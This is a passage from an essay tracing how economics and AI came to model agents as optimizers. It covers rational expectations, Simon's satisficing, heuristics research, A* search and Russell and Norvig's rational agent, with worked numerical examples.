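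Muth himself came to doubt the hypothesis. In the 1980s he tested it on forecasts from five businesses, and it failed, as did most of its rivals, though he noted that five businesses were too few to settle the matter. He wrote to Lovell in 1984 that his original paper had been mainly a reaction against very naive theories of expectations, and that economists should bring in the biases that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found.

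### From potatoes to monetary policy

Economists respected Muth's paper but made little use of it for a decade. The economic historian Kevin Hoover searched the JSTOR journal archive for "rational expectations" and found 38 uses in the 1960s, 509 in the 1970s and 3,150 in the 1980s. The growth came after economists at Carnegie and elsewhere applied the idea to whole economies.

Lucas first used rational expectations in a 1966 Carnegie memorandum, where he assumed that companies correctly foresee the entire future path of prices. In 1971 he and his colleague Edward Prescott allowed demand to vary at random and assumed that companies know the probabilities. They found that a competitive industry would then invest as if it were maximizing the total benefit to consumers. They could therefore solve one optimization problem, using Bellman's dynamic programming, to calculate what thousands of separate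 companies would do. Klein finds it ironic that methods developed for military planning later helped economists argue against government planning.

The argument that drew the most attention was about inflation. Suppose workers expect prices to rise by 2 percent and settle for a 2 percent raise. The central bank then creates enough money to push prices up by 5 percent. Labor has become cheaper for employers, so they hire more people. If workers always expect last year's inflation, the bank can do this again by letting inflation accelerate. But if they understand what the bank is doing, they ask for 5 percent from the start, and the extra money raises prices without creating jobs.

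Thomas Sargent, another economist who had taught at Carnegie, worked this out with Neil Wallace in the 1970s. As Lucas recalled at the panel, they took a standard model of the kind governments used, changed only its treatment of expectations, and found that it behaved completely differently. Many economists had a stake in those models, while few had a stake in the cobweb model.

This showed that conclusions about policy can depend heavily on a model's assumptions about forecasts, but not that people forecast rationally. Lucas said his own 1972 model, meant to explain why inflation and employment move together, "basically" did not work. He did not think this reflected badly on Muth's idea.

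### Does it matter if the assumptions are false?

Economists preferred the optimizer partly because they had reasons to think people behave like one, and partly because it made models easier to build, solve or test. People who model an AI system as an optimizer can have either kind of reason too.

Milton Friedman of the University of Chicago made the best-known defense of unrealistic assumptions before Muth wrote. Critics had long complained that economists treat people as lightning calculators of pleasure and pain. Friedman replied in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that a theory should be judged by whether its predictions are good enough for the purpose at hand. For example, we can predict an expert billiard player's shots well by assuming that the player calculates angles with formulas, even though the player doesn't, because someone who could not achieve much the same result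 would not be an expert.

If two theories predict equally well, choosing the simpler one is a matter of convenience and Friedman's advice is sensible, but whether they predict equally well is a question of truth. The billiard player example also favors Friedman's argument, because players take thousands of shots and immediately see whether each one worked. A manager may build two or three factories in a career and wait years to learn whether they were a good idea.

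In his Nobel lecture, Simon answered Friedman on several points, including Friedman's comparison of economic theory to the law of falling bodies, which ignores air resistance and still works for a heavy ball. Simon pointed out that the law works only where air resistance is small, so we would not use it for a weight sinking in molasses. A false assumption is harmless when it is nearly true in the case at hand, which someone has to check.

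Friedman had also suggested that economists could test the assumption of rationality only through its effects on markets. Simon replied that this would be true if we had no microscopes, but that researchers can watch people make decisions, second by second if necessary.

He also doubted that the market evidence favored maximizing. Economists often cite the fact that people buy less of a good when its price rises, but Gary Becker, a leading Chicago economist, had shown in 1962 that many other ways of choosing have the same result. For example, shoppers with $12 each might buy a random amount of coffee, without maximizing anything. At $2 a pound they can buy up to 6 pounds and would average 3. At $3 they can buy up to 4 and would average 2.

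Simon went on to say that no observed fact about whole markets requires maximization to explain it, though he admitted that he would need a much longer review to establish this. His evidence about individuals was stronger. Howard Kunreuther's studies of who buys flood insurance, like the experiments of Kahneman and Tversky, found that people's choices departed so far from expected utility theory that they were not even acting as if they had calculated expected utilities.

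Milton Friedman's defense could still hold despite this if the errors cancel out across a market. Simon answered that in important cases they do not. He cited work by Albert Ando and Benjamin Friedman on economies in which new information keeps arriving and people are still learning. In such economies, extra money may affect jobs and output for any finite length of time, even with rational expectations. Simon proposed that economists rerun their policy calculations with different assumptions about how people decide, and trust only the conclusions that hold under all of them.

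### Competition

The argument from competition is about whether companies really behave like profit maximizers. If companies that fail to maximize profit lose out to those that do, the survivors will behave like maximizers, whatever their managers are thinking. Muth's argument about predictable mistakes works in much the same way.

Competition removes costly mistakes but has less effect on small ones. In the potato market, the loss from a wrong forecast grows with the square of the error, because a straight-line supply rule implies quadratic costs. The cobweb farmers were wrong by $6 in year 2. A farmer who is wrong by $1 loses a thirty-sixth as much, and a perfect forecast may cost more than that loss. DeCanio argued more generally that competition drives out "irrational" producers only if rational expectations are cheap and easy enough to form.

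In Simon's own theory of organizations, a company can also survive without the highest possible profit, as long as it makes a positive profit, enough to keep its workers, customers and investors from leaving. It has to do better if its rivals do, but they may be satisficing too. Simon acknowledged that in several behavioral theories companies learn, and would come close to maximum profit if their surroundings stayed the same for long enough. But he thought surroundings usually change too much for that.

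Competition is therefore a good reason to expect few obvious mistakes that others could profit from in a market where many people are looking for them. It is a much weaker reason to think that any one company optimizes, and it does not apply to a chooser that faces no competition.

The argument also assumes that people can get the information they need. At the panel, the economist Robert Shiller said that when he tried to study forecasts of American house prices, he found no reliable index of them. He and Karl Case had to create one, and at first hardly anyone wanted it. Home buyers could not have been making the best statistical use of this data before then, because nobody had collected it.

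### The discipline of the optimizer

Lucas and Sargent valued rational expectations largely because it limited their own choices as modelers. Under the older rules, an economist could assume that farmers in the potato market corrected their forecasts by a quarter, half or nine tenths of the latest error, whichever fitted the data best, and a model with enough such choices can fit almost anything. Under rational expectations, the fraction has to be two thirds if a change is lasting, and if the data show one third, the model is wrong.

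Lucas told the panel that this changed macroeconomics from a field where any model seemed to fit the data to one where tests rejected nearly every model at once. For example, Sargent found that a well-regarded theory linking interest rates to expected inflation failed when he imposed the new restrictions.

This is a scientific advantage, but it does not make the assumption true. A model that is easy to refute is useful because we can find out that it is wrong, and these models often were. Economists could also have removed the free choices by measuring how much farmers actually correct their forecasts and putting that number into the model. Simon wanted this kind of observation, but it is slower and more expensive than working out an optimizer's behavior at a desk, and the answer may differ from one market to the next.

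Muth called rational expectations a "purely descriptive hypothesis" about businesses, and he wanted people to test it. Some later theorists openly treated it as a way of building models. In a 1979 manuscript that Klein quotes, Lucas wrote that one can ask whether a particular model has rational expectations, but "one cannot ask whether people in the United States have rational expectations". Taken literally, this means that no evidence about people could count for or against the assumption.

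Muth named Simon's alternative and argued against it with his point about predictable mistakes, which did not simply assume that everyone optimizes. Many later economists inherited the result. Hoover observed that by the 1990s rational expectations was a standard tool and younger economists hardly noted where it had come from.

### Simon leaves the field

Simon did little to develop a rival theory of the economy during these years. He told an interviewer in 1999 that after 1960, with a few exceptions, he had "philosophized" about economics. His research had moved to psychology and computing, and his main work of the period was *Human Problem Solving* (1972), written with Newell. This move began in the mid-1950s, too early for Muth's success to have caused it, but Simon's long quarrel with Carnegie's economists gave him little reason to return.

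In his lecture, Simon gave two reasons why economists had not adopted bounded rationality. Friedman and others had defended the old theory persuasively, and the spread of mathematics had given two generations of theorists elegant problems that let them put off dealing with untidy facts. Simon was on the losing side, so it is unsurprising that he attributed the old theory's survival more to convenience than to truth.

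But Simon also quoted the political saying "you can't beat something with nothing". He insisted that there were now plenty of alternatives and named more than half a dozen theories of the firm, including Cyert and March's, though he conceded that they did not yet form a coherent whole. An economist who accepted everything he said about human limits would still have had to choose among these theories, or find out how the people in question made decisions, before predicting a price.

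## Three later readings of bounded rationality, 1961–2020

Simon's idea spread beyond Carnegie, but the researchers who took it up disagreed about the optimizer. Some economists and computer scientists kept it but had it also weigh the time and other resources that deciding takes. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky used the optimizer as the standard for identifying people's mistakes. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, and his colleagues found simple rules that predicted better than a common optimizing method.

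### Paying for information

A buyer who wants the lowest price has to go from seller to seller, which takes time. In *The Economics of Information*, Stigler (1961) worked out how long she should keep searching. In his example, half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3.

| Sellers visited | Expected lowest price | Saving from the last visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50 | – |
| 2 | $2.25 | 25¢ |
| 3 | $2.125 | 12.5¢ |
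| 4 | $2.0625 | 6.25¢ |

A buyer should keep visiting sellers as long as the next visit saves her more than it costs. If each visit costs 10 cents, she should visit three sellers. If she wants ten units instead of one, each visit saves ten times as much, so she should visit six.

This buyer settles the number of visits in advance, but she can do better by deciding after each visit whether to continue. After hearing $3, she has an even chance of saving a dollar at the next shop, so another visit is worth 50 cents. After hearing $2, she should stop. On average, she will make two visits and spend $2.20 in all, compared with about $2.43 if she plans three visits. Harstad and Postlewaite (1979), in *Expected-Utility-Maximizing Price Search with Learning*, describe the general result that a buyer who knows how prices are distributed, and pays a fixed cost per visit, does best by setting a "reservation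 price" and taking the first offer that meets it. She behaves like Simon's satisficer, except that she has calculated her aspiration level, as the optimizing house seller did in Simon's 1955 paper.

Simon had already objected that choosers generally do not know enough to make this calculation. Stigler partly agreed. He wrote that a buyer in a wholly new market has no idea how much prices vary, and so cannot know how much searching is rational. He left that problem to others because he thought most buyers know roughly what to expect. This is plausible for people buying cars, which they have bought before, but much less plausible for a company choosing where to build its second factory.

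### Paying for thought

Stigler's model includes the buyer's cost of gathering information but not the effort of thinking about it. The British statistician I. J. Good had pointed out in 1952 that following the rules of rational behavior also takes time and effort. In 1971 he distinguished ordinary rationality from "type II" rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A chess player who is rational in this second sense and has a minute to move examines the lines that will lead her to the best move she can find in that minute.

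The statistician L. J. Savage doubted that anyone could build such a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires her to act on everything that follows logically from what she knows, so she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wanted to allow for that cost, but suspected that doing so would lead to a paradox.

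The best-known difficulty is a regress. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, explains it with a woman deciding how much to save for retirement. Thinking about the amount takes time and effort, so she should first decide how to think about it. But that decision does too, so she should first decide how to make it, and so on. If each decision has to be optimal, she never saves anything.

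Philosophers and economists have tried several ways out:

- Barton Lipman let the levels continue without end and proved that the problems converge on one that contains every option. But a problem with infinitely many levels hardly resembles the one the saver faces.
- Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, reached a less encouraging result. According to Thorstad, Mongin found that a solution exists only if the agent's way of deliberating leads to the same action whatever the world is like, which would mean ignoring the evidence.
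- Jon Elster proposed that the saver stop at some level and satisfice. Thorstad objects that she would still need an aspiration level and an order of search, and could deliberate about those too.

A better answer to the regress is to separate the standard for judging a decision from the procedure for making it. A saver may have thought for exactly the right length of time without working out what that length was. Thorstad separately judges the amount she saves, how she thought about it, and her choice to think that way, each by its own results. The saver can therefore be right to use a quick rule and still save the wrong amount. This stops the regress, because the judgments can hold without anyone deliberating at every level.

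It also keeps the optimizer as the standard. Thorstad considers a home seller, invented by the philosopher Michael Slote, who could get a higher price with no delay or risk but declines because the lower one is good enough. Thorstad sees no way for this to be rational, since the seller could at least give the extra money to charity. The objection doesn't apply to Simon's own satisficer, who settles for a price only when looking for a better one is difficult or costly.

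### Letting experience do the optimizing

Separating the standard from the procedure does not tell the saver which quick rule to use. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that finding the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original problem. They proposed that designers of AI systems optimize the program in advance instead of each decision. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, applied this idea to people. They define the best heuristic h for a situation as the one that maximizes

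E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of running h]

where E stands for an expected value, u for the person's utility, and the choice is limited to heuristics that a human brain can carry out. The person does not have to solve this problem. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved it already.

This is also the best answer to Simon's objection that people do not know how much time and effort thinking takes, because they can still learn from the results. Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* reports experiments in which people who at first thought too little or too much learned to adjust in the right direction. But like Friedman's billiard player, they had repeated practice, which people facing a one-time decision do not get.

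Lieder and his colleagues also used a computer to search for the best way to choose among several bets whose payoffs depended on the color of a ball drawn from an urn. Looking up each payoff cost the equivalent of 1 cent, and the largest payoff was 25 cents. When one color was much more likely than the others, the computer found a satisficing rule. The chooser looks only at what each bet pays for the most likely color and takes the first bet that pays at least 16 cents. In a later experiment, people used this rule very often when it was best. Overall, though, Lieder estimates that people were at most 88 percent as resource-rational as they could have been.

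In other tasks, people overthink. Lieder and Griffiths note that when people are paid to judge quickly whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, they collect more evidence than the best balance of speed and accuracy requires.

Resource-rational analysis can fit almost anything if researchers keep revising their assumptions about people's goals or the resources that thinking uses. The older economic models that Lucas criticized were flexible in a similar way. Predictions made before an experiment are therefore much better evidence than a good fit afterward. Lieder and Griffiths present the approach as a method for building models and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

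### Errors against a fixed standard

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to make two imaginary choices between gambles. The prizes were in Israeli pounds, and 3,000 pounds was about a family's monthly income.

| | Gamble | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 3,000 for certain | 80% |
| | 4,000 with a chance of 80% | 20% |
| Second choice | 3,000 with a chance of 25% | 35% |
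| | 4,000 with a chance of 20% | 65% |

No maximizer of expected utility could make both of the popular choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring the certain 3,000 means that

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

Preferring the 20 percent chance of 4,000 in the second choice means that

0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000)

Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first preference. At least 45 percent of the respondents must have made both choices. The second choice is the first with only a one-in-four chance of getting to play, so these people violated the independence axiom.

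Kahneman and Tversky explained the pattern by proposing that people give certainty extra weight. Similarly, people would pay more to remove the last bullet from a gun in Russian roulette than to reduce the number of bullets from four to three. Their prospect theory describes how people choose, but they kept expected utility and the laws of probability as the standard for good decisions.

In some experiments, the standard for a correct answer is beyond dispute. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and participants must work out the price of the ball. Many intelligent people answer 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10.

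Kahneman and Tversky treated such choices between gambles as errors because people normally correct their preferences once they notice an inconsistency. But someone could understand the conflict between these two choices, keep both, and reject the independence axiom. The experiment shows that people depart from expected utility theory, but it takes a separate argument to show that they are wrong to do so.

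In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that scientists tend to turn their tools into theories. Psychologists began to describe the mind as an intuitive statistician only after statistical tests had become routine in their own laboratories, in about 1955. Simon wrote to Gigerenzer and Goldstein that he liked the general argument but found it a bit one-sided. If the two are right, psychologists began comparing people with statisticians partly because they used statistical tools themselves, though the comparison could still be a good standard.

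Some apparent errors may also reflect a sensible use of limited time. One of Kahneman and Tversky's best-known findings was anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In Lieder's model, people start from that number and adjust their estimate in small steps. Each step takes time, so it can be best to stop while the estimate is still too close to the starting number. The model predicted that people would be more biased when delays were penalized more heavily and less biased when errors were, and two experiments confirmed this. By that account the bias is real, but someone with the same brain and the same deadline could not do much better.

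### Rules that ignore information

Gigerenzer's group studied what it called fast-and-frugal heuristics, which use little information and little computation. One of these, take-the-best, is a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two German cities has more people.

1. She looks at the most reliable clue first, such as whether a city has a team in the top soccer league. A clue's reliability is the share of past pairs it got right, among those in which only one city had the feature.
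2. If only one of the two cities has a team, she picks that city and stops.
3. If both or neither do, she goes on to the next most reliable clue. If she runs out of clues, she guesses.

She would pick a city with a soccer team over one with a university, a state government and a fast train line, because she never gets to the other three clues. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, uses all the clues, weighting them to minimize the squared errors on the known cases.

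Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999), in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, compared the methods on 20 data sets, with subjects ranging from high school dropout rates to the fertility of fish. They also included tallying, which counts the clues in favor of each option, weighting them equally. They first tested each method on the same cases they had fitted it to, then fitted it to half the cases and tested its predictions on the other half.

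| Method | Clues used, on average | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression was the best method on the cases used to fit it and the worst on new ones, a problem called overfitting. A method that can adjust many weights will fit chance patterns in its data, which do not recur in new cases, along with the real pattern.

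A café owner can have the same problem with a single number. Suppose her long-run average is 53 bowls of soup a day, with a daily standard deviation of 10, but she does not know the average. She can estimate it by averaging her own sales so far or use a friend's rule of thumb, which is 50.

| Days of sales | Typical error of her average | Error of the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 bowls | 3 bowls |
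| 25 | 2 bowls | 3 bowls |
| 100 | 1 bowl | 3 bowls |

Her average always has the smallest squared error on the days she has already seen, just as regression does on known cases. After four days, it still predicts future sales less accurately than a rule that ignores her sales, but by the 25th day it is more accurate. Optimizing on past data therefore tends to work better when there is a lot of it and the future resembles the past.

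The simple rule also has to suit the situation. If the friend had said 30, the owner should have ignored him after four days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2016 comparison in which almost every data set had a simple rule that predicted it well, but no single rule did well on all of them. Picking a suitable rule takes knowledge or data.

The owner can do better still by combining her two estimates. After four days, giving her own average a weight of one quarter and the rule of thumb three quarters reduces her typical error to about 2.6 bowls. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors*, found something similar for take-the-best and tallying. They proved that both are limiting cases of Bayesian inference, the method of updating prior beliefs by the laws of probability, in which the prior beliefs are so strong that the data cannot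 change the weights. Ordinary regression is at the other extreme, with no useful prior beliefs. In all their simulations, methods between these extremes did best. The 1999 comparison thus showed the weakness of one optimizing method, and a better one could use the information that take-the-best ignores.

Later work on small data sets supports the same conclusion. In *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on millions of artificial data sets, from which it learned what kinds of pattern are likely. On real data sets with up to 10,000 cases, it predicted better than the leading earlier methods. They did not test it against take-the-best, but its success suggests that strong assumptions about likely patterns help more than simplicity does.

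### The optimizer as an ideal

The most direct argument that a more capable agent would become an optimizer draws on Kahneman and Tversky's work. If limited minds cause departures from expected utility, a mind with fewer limits should depart from it less. This assumes that the departures are errors, which is disputed in the case of the gambles.

Resource-rational analysis gives better support because it explains why the gap should close. As thinking uses fewer resources and the agent can run more programs, the penalty for computation in Lieder and Griffiths's formula shrinks, and the best program comes closer to one that maximizes expected utility. This holds only if the agent's problems don't grow as fast as its abilities. A chess player gains less from a faster computer if her opponent has one too.

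Research on simple rules also shows that an agent can do worse by copying part of an ideal method. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* explains that philosophers who theorize about ideal agents often assume that real ones should try to approximate them. The café owner who drops the rule of thumb after four days and trusts only her own data is behaving more like a statistician, but she makes larger errors. She needs more days of sales or better prior beliefs. More computing power would not help her, since she can already work out an average.

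Even resource-rational analysis supports the optimizer model only for an agent that already has a utility function, because its formula includes one from the start. Simon's jobseeker, for example, had no common measure for salary and climate, and thinking faster would not provide one.

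## From heuristic search to the rational agent in AI textbooks, 1968–2020

Early AI programs, such as the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver, had goals rather than utility functions and stopped at the first solution they found. By 1995 Russell and Norvig, in what became the field's standard textbook, were describing AI as the design of agents that choose the best action they can. Researchers made this change in several steps, and not always because satisficing had failed.

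### A heuristic with a guarantee

In the 1960s, there were two kinds of method for finding a path through a network, such as a route between cities or a series of steps in a proof. Mathematicians had algorithms that always found the shortest path, but they paid less attention to whether a computer could finish the work. AI programmers used knowledge of the particular problem to narrow the search, as when Herbert Gelernter's geometry program used diagrams, but they generally could not guarantee the shortest path. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) combined the two approaches in an algorithm called A\*.

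A\* gives each place n a score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal. The program always explores the place with the lowest score next, and stops when that place is the goal. On a road map, the straight-line distance to the goal can serve as h.

Suppose a driver can get from Start to Goal through either Ash or Birch.

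| Town | Road from Start | Road to Goal | Straight line to Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 20 miles | 60 miles | 40 miles |
| Birch | 40 miles | 30 miles | 28 miles |

The search then goes as follows:

| Step | Place explored | Scores of the places still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | Ash 20 + 40 = 60, Birch 40 + 28 = 68 |
| 2 | Ash | Birch 68, Goal (through Ash) 20 + 60 = 80 |
| 3 | Birch | Goal (through Birch) 40 + 30 = 70 |
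| 4 | Goal | Stop, with a route of 70 miles |

After step 2 the program has a complete 80-mile route. A satisficer in Simon's sense who wanted any route under 90 miles would take it. A\* continues because a route through Birch might be as short as 68 miles, and it finds one of 70.

Hart and colleagues called an algorithm admissible if it always finds a shortest path. They proved that A\* is admissible as long as h never overestimates the remaining distance. Suppose the program were about to return the 80-mile route although a 70-mile route existed. Some town on the shorter route would still be waiting to be explored. Its score would be at most 70, because h never overestimates, so the program would explore it before returning the 80-mile route. But if the driver wrongly believed that Birch was 45 miles from Goal, Birch would score 85 and the program would return the longer route.

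They also proved that, if the estimates for different places are consistent with one another, no other admissible algorithm with the same information can explore fewer places, apart from ties. With an estimate of zero everywhere, A\* still finds the shortest route, but it has to search in every direction. A good heuristic shortens the search while A\* still guarantees the shortest route, which makes it a clear example of Minsky's point that "heuristic" is not the opposite of "foolproof".

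Hart and colleagues did not insist on a minimal-cost path, though. They wrote that someone who "would be satisfied with a solution path whose cost is not necessarily minimal" could choose a larger estimate of the remaining distance, such as the miles east plus the miles north. For a goal 30 miles east and 40 miles north, that gives 70 miles instead of the straight-line 50. The search would often be shorter, and the path would usually still have minimal cost. They thought such a method might be more desirable than any admissible one. A\* made optimal answers available for more problems, but its inventors let users decide whether an optimal answer was worth the extra work.

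### Newell's rational agent

Twelve years later, in *The Knowledge Level*, the first presidential address of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Simon's partner Newell (1980) described intelligent systems in a way that left out search. Engineers can describe a computer as circuits, as logic or as a program, and a programmer can mostly ignore the circuits. Newell proposed another level of description above the program, where we describe a system as an agent that has knowledge, goals and possible actions.

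Such an agent selects an action when it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. Newell called this the principle of rationality, and it is the only law that governs the agent. We constantly use it to predict what other people will do. If a woman knows where a restaurant is and has promised to meet us there, we can expect her to turn up without any theory of her brain.

Newell wrote that the principle does not contain "any notion of optimal or best", unlike many laws of physics, such as the law that light takes the quickest path. If the woman knows that both the bus and the train will get her there on time, the principle selects both and does not determine which she will take. If she also wants to save money and only the bus is cheap, an additional rule favors the bus because it serves both goals.

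Newell thought that when goals conflict, it might be impossible to determine at this level what an agent will do. His example was Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a king makes his daughter's lover choose between two doors. A tiger is behind one, and a beautiful woman he will have to marry is behind the other. The princess learns which door is which and signals to him, but Stockton ends the story without revealing where she sent him. Newell argued that even a complete account of her knowledge and goals might not tell us, because nothing guarantees that a person's goals are compatible or that some higher principle will settle the conflict.

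Expected utility theory would settle the princess's choice by assigning her a utility for each outcome. Newell knew this and rejected it as a solution to his problem. In a footnote, he objected that such theories credit the agent with a complete set of preferences, which directly specify what it will choose in every situation. They therefore no longer explain the choice by connecting the agent's actions to its goals through what it knows. Newell was objecting to utility as an explanation, which leaves open whether a designer should build a machine with a utility function. But his objection shows that in 1980 a leading AI researcher who knew the economists' theory could still choose to describe rational agents without making them optimizers.

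Newell traced his view of adaptive systems back to Simon's *Administrative Behavior*, but he placed the limits that interested Simon at the program level, where search takes place. At the knowledge level, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Newell admitted that this assumption is a poor predictor of what someone will know shortly after learning a new set of mathematical axioms. Bounded rationality thus remained in his account of how machines work but was no longer part of what made an agent rational.

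### Probability and utility return

Newell's principle works best when an agent knows what its actions will do, but a doctor, for example, can rarely be certain that a treatment will work. Russell and Subramanian trace a similar principle to John McCarthy, who proposed in 1958 that a program should take any action it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals.

Programs that gave expert advice in the 1970s had to deal with this problem. MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, attached a "certainty factor" to each of its rules and combined the factors with a simple formula. If two findings each supported a diagnosis with a strength of 0.6, together they supported it with a strength of

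0.6 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.84

This is reasonable for two independent findings. But if two nurses report a fever they both read from the same chart, the second report adds nothing, and the formula counts the evidence twice.

Peter Cheeseman argued in "In Defense of Probability" (1985) that ordinary probability theory, used correctly, was enough for reasoning under uncertainty. Many AI researchers had rejected it, partly because it seemed to require too many numbers. A program that considers 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient may need a probability for each of 2<sup>30</sup> combinations, which is more than a billion. Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) popularized his solution, Bayesian networks, which record which facts directly influence which others. If each fact depends directly on at most three others, 30 × 2³ = 240 numbers are enough. The network can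 also show that pieces of evidence share a source, such as when two nurses' reports are based on the same chart.

This only partly answered Simon's objection that choosers lack the information and computing power to work with probabilities. Calculations in a large network can still take far too long, and someone has to supply the 240 numbers.

Probabilities alone do not determine what to do, so researchers turned to decision theory. Suppose a patient has a 90 percent chance of having the flu and a 10 percent chance of having a dangerous infection. Antibiotics do 1 unit of harm, and leaving the infection untreated does 100. Treating the patient has an expected harm of 1 and waiting has an expected harm of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so an advisory program should recommend treatment even though the patient probably has the flu. Eric Horvitz and David Heckerman promoted programs that used decision theory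 in this way instead of imitating the reasoning of human experts.

The nurses' reports are a good argument for probability over certainty factors, but they do not favor maximizing over satisficing. A program with perfect probabilities could still satisfice, for example by accepting the first treatment that gives the patient at least a 95 percent chance of recovery. The case for utilities was separate. Jon Doyle, in an encyclopedia article on bounded rationality, described problem-solving programs as replacing expected utility with sets of goals that an agent either achieves or does not. He warned that such goals can contain too little information about preferences for a program to act effectively, so it needs some way to fill the gaps. Utilities are one way, since a doctor can use them to weigh an unlikely disaster against a likely nuisance.

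Horvitz also took up the problem of limited time. In *Bounded optimality*, he lists papers from 1988 and 1989 on urgent decisions, deadlines and reasoning with scarce resources. He used "flexible" algorithms, which produce a rough answer early and improve it over time, so that a program can compare the value of a better answer with the harm of waiting for it. Doyle says that both Simon and Good informed this line of research. It kept Simon's concern with limited time but followed Good in counting the time used against the value to be maximized.

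### How textbooks defined the field

The definitions in AI textbooks changed over the same period. In 1978 Richard Bellman, who had mocked Simon's forecasts twenty years earlier, defined AI as the automation of activities we associate with human thinking, such as decision-making, problem solving and learning. Eugene Charniak and Drew McDermott (1985) called it "the study of mental faculties through the use of computational models". Nils Nilsson, one of the inventors of A\*, used logic throughout *Principles of Artificial Intelligence* (1980) to represent a system's knowledge. Newell admired the book as the first attempt to write an AI textbook like a basic text in science or engineering.

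Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, organized the field around the rational agent, which they defined as "one that does the right thing". As a first approximation, they took the right action to be the one that would make the agent most successful. Later editions made the optimizing explicit by defining a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome.

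In the preface to the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Russell and Norvig counted more than 600 universities and colleges that had adopted the first. They also wrote that the opening part now acknowledged the historical contributions of economics, game theory and control theory. A student who learned AI from the first edition could easily have learned to define an intelligent agent as an optimizer, with little sense that economists had been arguing about that model for decades.

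Russell and Norvig gave two main reasons for preferring the rational agent. One was that it includes actions that don't depend on logical reasoning, such as pulling a hand away from a hot stove, a reflex that works better than careful deliberation. The other was that rationality has a precise mathematical standard that applies in any environment, whereas human behavior is the product of one particular environment. They compared AI to aviation, which succeeded after engineers stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics.

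These are good reasons not to define AI as imitating logicians or people, but they don't count against a satisficing machine, which need not imitate anyone and can follow a precise rule. The comparison with aviation even suits such a machine fairly well, because engineers design airplanes to meet specifications.

From the second edition of the textbook onward, Russell and Norvig credit Simon with showing that satisficing describes actual human behavior better than optimizing does. Near the end of the book, they reject it as a way to specify intelligent machines because Simon's theory does not define what counts as good enough. Russell and Subramanian made a similar complaint in 1995, granting that satisficing has descriptive value but writing that "no general prescriptive framework for bounded rationality was developed".

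Russell and Norvig are right that Simon's theory does not define "good enough", and the simplified house sale showed how much depends on choosing a sensible standard. But expected utility theory does not supply the utilities either. Russell and Subramanian describe the utility function as external to the agent and part of the designer's problem. A designer who can write down a utility for every outcome can usually also write down an acceptable level of it. A stronger objection is that a threshold does not determine which acceptable option a machine will choose, so it specifies the machine's behavior less fully than maximization does.

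By the standard set at the start, Russell and Norvig gave a partial argument for the rational agent. They named satisficing as an alternative and gave a reason against it that did not assume their conclusion. But they put much more effort into arguing against logic and human imitation, and they presented perfect rationality as a working hypothesis that simplifies the problem and suits most of the field's basic material. This is a reason of convenience, like some of those economists had given, and most students inherited the resulting model.

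### Four kinds of rationality

In the same year as the textbook's first edition, Russell was arguing elsewhere that perfect rationality was a poor foundation for AI. He and Devika Subramanian wrote that it "imposes fundamentally unsatisfiable requirements" and had opened a wide gap between theory and practice. They distinguished four things that a designer might aim for:

- Perfect rationality: at every moment the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has perceived. Since working out this action takes time, no such agent exists outside trivial environments.
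- Calculative rationality: the agent eventually arrives at the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.
- Metalevel rationality: for each decision, the agent chooses the best combination of thinking and acting. This is how they interpret Good's type II rationality. Choosing what to think about takes time too.
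- Bounded optimality: the agent runs the best program that its machine can run in its environment.

They favored bounded optimality because designers control programs, and a program produces both the thinking and the action. They wrote the best program as

l<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>l in L<sub>M</sub></sub> V(l, M, **E**)

Here M is the machine, L<sub>M</sub> is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is the set of environments it may face, each with a probability. V is the average utility of what happens when the machine runs program l in those environments, and "argmax" means the program with the highest V.

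Russell and Subramanian illustrated the idea with a machine that reads zip codes and sorts mail. Two of the decision procedures from their numerical example can serve as programs for reading zip codes. The quick one takes 5 seconds and is right half the time, while the careful one takes 7 seconds and is right 70 percent of the time. The next letter arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds, and the program earns nothing for a letter it has not finished reading by then.

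| Machine | Quick program | Careful program |
|---|---|---|
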